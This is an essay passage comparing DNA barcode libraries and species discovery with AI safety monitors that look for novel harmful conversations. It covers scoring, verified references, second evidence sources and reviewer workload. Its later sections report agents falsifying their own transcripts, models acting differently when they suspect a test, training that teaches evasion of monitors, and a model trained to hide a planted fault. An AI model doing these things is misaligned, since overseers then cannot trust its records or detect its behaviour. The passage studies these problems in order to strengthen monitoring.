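An AI developer could copy most of this system. It would give each unexplained behaviour a permanent code, link that code to the transcripts in which the behaviour occurred, and follow a written rule for splitting or merging codes. *Clio* would leave no record of a behaviour seen only once, because it drops small clusters to protect privacy. A safety team with permission to keep transcripts could start a group from a single conversation, as BOLD does from a single sequence.

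Rare topics also disappear when researchers build categories from the data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derived a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts without starting from an existing list, then compared it with the MIT taxonomy. Some MIT topics had no full match because the posts that discussed them were too few to form a category.

Machine-learning researchers study a related task called novel class discovery, in which a program uses what it learned from known categories to group unlabelled items from new ones. A monitor's situation is closer to generalized category discovery, where the unlabelled items come from both known and new categories. The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) distinguishes the two tasks in this way.

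*Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of scoring the generalized task has hidden a lot of misfiling. Recent programs have one output for each known category and some unnamed outputs for new groups. The standard score matches outputs to true categories in whatever way gives the highest accuracy, even if that changes the meaning of a known category's output. In one example, the output for a known bird receives 7 pictures of that bird and 46 of a new one, while an unnamed output receives 5 pictures of the new bird and 44 of the known one. Only 12 of these 102 answers are right, but the standard score swaps the meanings of the two outputs and counts 90 as right.

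When Wang and colleagues kept the meanings of the known outputs fixed when scoring a method called GET, its accuracy on new categories of pressed plants fell from 41.1% to 17.1%. On CIFAR-10, where the categories are easy to tell apart, this made no difference. Tests of a monitor that forms its own categories should therefore keep the meanings of the existing categories fixed. Otherwise, a new harm that the monitor puts in an existing category may count as a success.

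Developers also need a way to revise the named categories. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a list of patient behaviours that create risks when a language model acts as a clinician. A panel of clinicians reviewed the draft list under rules set in advance. The review led to six mergers, four clearer definitions and two additions, one covering patients who withhold information because of stigma. The panel relied on expert judgement, whereas BOLD and UNITE revise their groups as new specimens arrive.

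### Adding verified references

A few well-chosen additions can improve a DNA library. For *Be positive*, Mugnai et al. (2023) collected animals from the Mediterranean seabed, had specialists identify them, and added 116 barcodes to a library of 293,580 sequences. The additions enlarged the library by only 0.04%, but four classification programs could then give more precise names to about 0.6–1% of 7,179 sequence variants from the same sea.

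*Improving Metabarcoding Taxonomic Assignment* reports a bigger gain for fish from the Pacific coast of North America. Adding 253 species from the California Current allowed the identification of 16 native taxa and 17.0% of all reads from seawater samples. This percentage measures something different from the one in Mugnai et al., who counted each distinct sequence once, because a few abundant fish can supply many reads.

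New references can also make results worse. In the Mediterranean test, adding them gave 6 to 26 variants a less precise name, depending on the program. Mugnai et al. think the cause was mislabelled sequences already in the library, which conflicted with the correct new ones. Records that can be checked are therefore more useful. When Ratnasingham and Hebert set up the BIN system, 99.7% of BOLD's own records had a link to a preserved specimen and a location, while only 14.5% of the records imported from GenBank listed even a country.

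For AI, the closest equivalent to a verified reference is a transcript that a person has checked, stored with the model version and the tools it used. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to one monitor's reference data removed most of its false alarms in that language. A monitor that looks up similar past cases could also be given examples of a newly discovered harm without retraining. *CLIBD* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with insects, comparing each new specimen with stored images and barcodes. Matching barcodes identified 90.4% of specimens correctly when their species was among the stored examples but absent from training, and 95.6% when the species had been used in training. Matching images was much less accurate, at 45.0% and 59.3% respectively. CLIBD returns the label of the nearest stored specimen even when the right species is missing, so somebody still has to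 find the first example of a new harm.

Biologists can also improve a library by removing references. Insects made up 75.5% of the general library that Mugnai et al. started with, and some programs reported insects in samples from the seabed. Deleting the insects left more sequences unnamed, but most of the names those sequences lost had been wrong. This worked because biologists didn't expect to find insects on the seabed. An AI developer can rarely rule out a harm with as much confidence. The developer of a coding agent might drop examples of emotional manipulation as irrelevant, but the agent could still manipulate its user.

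### A second kind of evidence

A specimen's location can show that its name is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe a survey that reported seven species of *Chelonus* wasps from the Galápagos Islands, including one first described from Canada. The surveyors had used printed identification keys, which use a series of questions to narrow a specimen down to one of the listed species. An undescribed wasp will often seem to match one of them, so a key can misidentify a specimen just as software can. BOLD holds 93 clusters of *Chelonus* from Canada, and none has turned up in the American tropics, so the Canadian name is almost certainly wrong.

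A second source of data can also help to find an unknown specimen. Impiö and Raitoharju (2024), in *Improving Taxonomic Image-based Out-of-distribution Detection With DNA Barcodes*, consider a biologist who photographs every animal in a sample and sequences the sample in bulk. The DNA shows that an unlisted species is present, but not which animal it is. Their method prioritises photographs that the network assigned to the unlisted species' closest relatives. They tested it on 39 groups of freshwater animals, leaving out one at a time. For a detector based on the largest logit, with the cutoff set to catch 95% of the unlisted animals' images, the false positive rate fell from 49% to 34%. They seem to have chosen one setting using the same data, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on other data.

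The method did badly when physical resemblance did not reflect relatedness. The network mistook 41% of the images of *Sphaerium*, a small clam, for *Oxyethira*, a caddisfly that is one of its most distant relatives in the dataset.

This practice carries over well, provided the second source is separate. A model's reply and its written reasoning aren't separate sources, because the same model produces both. Network logs, file changes and permission records come from other software, and this kind of evidence first drew OpenAI's attention to its agents in June and July 2026. Some of those agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, so the second record also has to be kept where the agent can't edit it.

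### Where the comparison fails

Species share a tree of descent, so the distance between two barcodes indicates how closely related the organisms are. Ratnasingham and Hebert note that barcodes rarely differ by more than 2% within a named animal species, while most species differ from their closest relative by more than 4%. Conversations have no family tree, and the distance between two of them depends on the network that turned them into numbers.

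Biologists set their cutoff by testing rather than deriving it from the evolutionary tree. They tried 60 cutoffs on eight collections of identified animals and found that the best ones lay between 0.7% and 1.8%. They then chose a higher value, 2.2%, for the first step because the second step could split groups that were too large. AI researchers could run the same kind of test on behaviours that people have already sorted, to see whether any measure of distance groups those that need the same response. The biologists' best cutoffs were similar for birds, fish and moths, which is a reason to trust them for unstudied animals, but distance has been much less consistent for AI. Adding it to a guard model helped with jailbreaks but barely helped with insecure code.

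A beetle's DNA barcode is the same whether or not anyone sequences it, but a language model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Training a model on a monitor's verdicts may also teach it to avoid being flagged while keeping the unwanted behaviour. To reduce these risks, a monitor can use evidence that is hard for the model to change. For example, functional attribution still detected a planted fault in a model trained to make its activations look normal. That training did not target functional attribution, so the result doesn't show that the method would survive a direct attempt to evade it.

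The Canadian library keeps the animals and their DNA as well as the barcodes, so a taxonomist can check a doubtful name years later. Rechecking an AI conversation can be harder, because the company may have deleted it for privacy and the model may answer differently if somebody asks the same question again. But AI records have an advantage over specimens, because a company can copy a saved transcript exactly. If it has also kept the model and the state of its tools, it can restart an agent just before an incident and count how often the behaviour recurs, although this won't recreate outside websites or the people involved.

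In biology, an unfamiliar sample is not in itself cause for alarm. Fujisawa and Imai call unlisted samples "the norm rather than an exception", and point out that a species missing from the library isn't necessarily new to science. An unnamed fly can wait years for a name, but a safety monitor may have only seconds to decide whether to stop an agent. Biosecurity officers also need to know quickly whether an unfamiliar insect is dangerous, and for that they need evidence of danger as well as novelty. AI developers could likewise separate the two. The system would save and group conversations flagged as "new", but would block a conversation only if there were a sign of harm. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also lets some dangerous actions go ahead, so it suits a chatbot better than an agent with administrator access.

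### A hundred dangerous conversations in ten million

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, and 100 of them are dangerous in ways that no monitor has learned to recognise. Nobody knows the real number. The best monitor in the MOOD tests of unseen misbehaviour caught 39% of it, with a cutoff set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. At those rates, it would flag 39 of the 100 dangerous conversations and 99,999 of the others, so about one flag in 2,600 would be right.

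At the same rates, about eight in nine flags would be correct in an insect survey where 17% of specimens were unknown, as in Fujisawa and Imai's data.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, reading all the flagged conversations takes about 8,300 hours. About 1,200 people could finish in a day if each read for seven hours. If the 10 million conversations arrive over a month with 20 working days, 60 people could do it. A team that can read only 1,000 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, has a 32% chance of seeing at least one dangerous conversation, compared with about 1% without the monitor.

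A stricter cutoff would help only if recall did not fall too far. The false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.04% for one flag in 100 to be right at 39% recall. In the MOOD tests, however, much of the benefit of measuring distance had already disappeared at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

A second check could reduce the work further. In the table, this check is assumed to keep 80% of the true flags and normally remove 99% of the false ones. In the last row, half of the false flags have a cause, such as an unfamiliar language, that also misleads the second check.

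| | True flags | All flags | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor alone | 39 | about 100,000 | 8,300 hours |
| With a separate second check | 31 | about 1,000 | 86 hours |
| With a second check that shares half the false alarms | 31 | about 50,500 | 4,200 hours |

Twelve or thirteen people could do the reading in the second row in a day, but the third row would still take about 600 people. A second monitor therefore saves much less work if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

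Provisional groups could also save time. If software sorted the 100,000 flags into 500 groups of about 200, a reviewer could read five from each, or 2,500 in total, in 208 hours. If the 39 dangerous conversations formed their own group, the reviewer would read five of them. If they were scattered across 39 different groups, the reviewer would have a 63% chance of reading at least one, and finding it would not lead to the other 38.
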